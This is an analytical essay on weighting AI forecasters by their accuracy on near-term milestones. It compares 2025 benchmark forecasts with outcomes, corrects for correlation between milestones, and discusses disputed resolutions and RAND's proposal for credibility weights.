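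In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, much sooner than most respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
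|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

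The forecasters' benchmark predictions were mostly close, although they underestimated Cybench by 20 points and revenue by nearly half. The more important result for weighting is that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The group with later timelines did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Epoch AI suggests that benchmarks may separate the two camps so poorly because people can expect HLMI late for different reasons. Some may expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others may think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real jobs. A late forecaster of the second kind can give the same benchmark forecasts as an early one. Their likelihood ratio is then 1 on every benchmark question, however many resolve, and only questions about what the scores lead to can distinguish them.

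### One surprise, many resolved questions

Multiplying probabilities across milestones wrongly treats each one as separate evidence, since a single better model or training method can settle many questions at once. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%, although it hardly changed the best RE-Bench score. Scores on the five benchmarks are generally quite correlated, and Epoch AI thinks this may be because they all measure one underlying capability.

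If $n$ milestones all have the same correlation $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information about the overall pace as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 milestones are worth 3. A thousand milestones would be worth only 3.3.

Suppose a forecaster who expects fast AI progress gave each of 20 milestones a 60% chance, one who expects slow progress gave each 40%, and 14 of them happen. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the fast-progress forecaster by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5, so even starting odds become 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 to 1. Tempering can count the 20 milestones as only 3 observations by raising these odds to the power 3/20, which reduces them to 1.6 to 1.

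| How the 20 milestones count | BMA weight of the fast forecaster | Mean share, flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| As 20 observations | 96% | 71% |
| As 3 observations | 62% | 54% |

The same correction matters for the XPT result. If the four AI questions reflect a single surprise about the pace of progress, the ratio of 65 should shrink to its fourth root, 2.8. The domain experts would then have 74% of the weight rather than 98%.

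A power is a rough fix, because the actual dependence varies from question to question. The exact method uses the joint probability each forecaster gave to the milestone outcomes. Suppose each milestone has an 80% chance if progress is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. One forecaster gave fast progress a 50% chance and another gave it 20%, so their forecasts for any one milestone are 50% and 32%. If 14 of 20 happen, multiplying these forecasts gives the first forecaster 99% of the weight. But 14 successes are mainly evidence that progress was fast, and the first forecaster gave that only 2.5 times the probability the other did. The right weight is 71%, and further milestones could barely raise it.

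Surveys rarely ask for joint forecasts, so analysts have to guess at them. Repeated surveys avoid this problem if forecasters can revise their answers after each outcome. Each new forecast then already reflects the earlier outcomes, so it is correct to multiply the successive forecasts, as in the ordinary BMA formula. LEAP's design has this advantage, provided the analyst uses the latest forecast made before each outcome rather than a set of forecasts all made at the same time.

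The date of a forecast also matters when comparing forecasters. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3 passed the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 a year early, and that people who answered after its announcement gave much higher forecasts. Without a correction for the date, forecasters would get more weight just for answering late.

### When nobody agrees whether it happened

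ESPAI counts a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, even if none chooses to. Respondents expected AI to beat people at Angry Birds within about four years. By 2023 no system had publicly done so, but perhaps no well-funded lab had seriously tried.

The StarCraft II question required AI to beat the best human players at least half the time. By 2019, a system could beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. The person who scored the 2016 forecasts first counted this as a success, then changed the ruling after readers objected.

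Deciding whether a milestone was met can change forecasters' weights more than years passing without the predicted AI arriving. If one forecaster gave the milestone a 50% chance and another gave it 10%, ruling that it was met multiplies the first forecaster's weight relative to the second's by 5, while ruling that it wasn't divides it by 1.8. The relative weight therefore differs by a factor of 9 depending on the ruling.

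An analyst who is unsure whether a milestone was met can update the weights without deciding either way. Suppose the first forecaster gave the milestone a probability of 0.5 and the second gave it 0.1, and the reported facts are 1.5 times as likely if it was met as if it wasn't. The first forecaster's likelihood is then proportional to 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25 and the second's to 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 = 1.05, so the odds favoring the first forecaster over the second rise by only 19%. This limits the effect of a doubtful case on the weights, although the figure of 1.5 is also a judgment.

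Some questions become impossible to score. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but the company removed that category during the year. Other questions are worded vaguely. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians could agree that a problem had been solved and still disagree about whether AI's help was substantial.

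LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the forecasting benchmark described earlier. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans there, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable, not that AI had won. Good Judgment had already objected, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the institute's summary of the forecasts left out nuances in the full report. Both commentators have a stake, since Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and Telling the Future's writer works with an AI forecasting company. A survey can prevent some of these arguments by naming in advance who will judge and what margin counts as a win.

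### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

Scoring milestones, even perfectly, helps only if people who forecast them well also forecast HLMI well. The geopolitical tournaments give some reason to expect this, since accurate forecasters tended to stay accurate across many topics. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Their advantage therefore lasted most of a year, but a typical HLMI forecast looks decades ahead.

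Longer records are slowly becoming available. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 questions about AI that it had commissioned on the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Such questions can show whether accuracy declines over horizons of several years, but not over twenty years.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill transfers easily. Someone who is well calibrated on whether a model will pass 90% on a test next year can still be badly calibrated on a distant, vaguely defined event. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed.

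Accuracy may not carry over from one type of question to another, even when their horizons are similar. AI forecasters, for example, now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if A happens, how likely is B?"), they did significantly worse.

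In the XPT, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various existential risks. Accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about the long term, so giving the accurate ones more weight would hardly change the pooled forecast. This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, as is sometimes claimed, because the long-term outcomes needed to test that are still unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute plans a first check in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves.

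An analyst who doubts that the milestone record is relevant to HLMI can include that doubt in the calculation. Suppose the analyst gives a 30% chance that it is relevant, and would otherwise keep equal weights. The fast forecaster, who had 62% of the weight after the correction for dependence, then gets 0.3 × 62% + 0.7 × 50% = 54%, compared with 96% when the 20 milestones were treated as independent.

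Shifting weight from superforecasters to domain experts may make the pooled AGI date later, even though the experts expected faster progress on the XPT's AI questions and were more accurate. In LEAP's 2026 results, the superforecasters' median year for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'. This shows only that a good record on benchmarks doesn't reliably go with an early AGI date, not that the shift would be a mistake, because the two projects have different participants and questions.

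### The proposal for credibility weights

In an April 2026 report from the research organization RAND, Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to earn "credibility weights" on questions that resolve soon. They propose frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with standard wording and resolution rules. Organizers would track the accuracy of different kinds of forecaster, such as machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets, and use it to weight their longer-term predictions. They say that how to extend such weights to distant questions "remains an open problem".

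Forecasts of AI benchmark scores already provide some evidence on how groups of forecasters differ. In an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still forecast too low. This agrees with the AI results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). For AGI, though, Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more.

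Dependence between milestones limits how fast analysts could learn the weights from such tournaments. Suppose that 60% of milestones happen, and that one forecaster gives each milestone a 60% chance while another gives each 40%. An analyst needs about 96 independent outcomes before the first forecaster's lead is reliable, meaning an average lead of two standard deviations. If the milestones in each tournament provide only as much information as 3 independent outcomes, the analyst needs 32 tournaments. At two a year, the last would finish around 2042, the year in which the latest ESPAI pool reaches a 50% chance of HLMI.

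Larger differences in skill would show up sooner. With a correlation of 0.3, though, adding questions to each round would help very little. Running more rounds would help more, as would choosing questions that don't all depend on the same models, for instance by asking about company revenue, hiring and robots as well as test scores.
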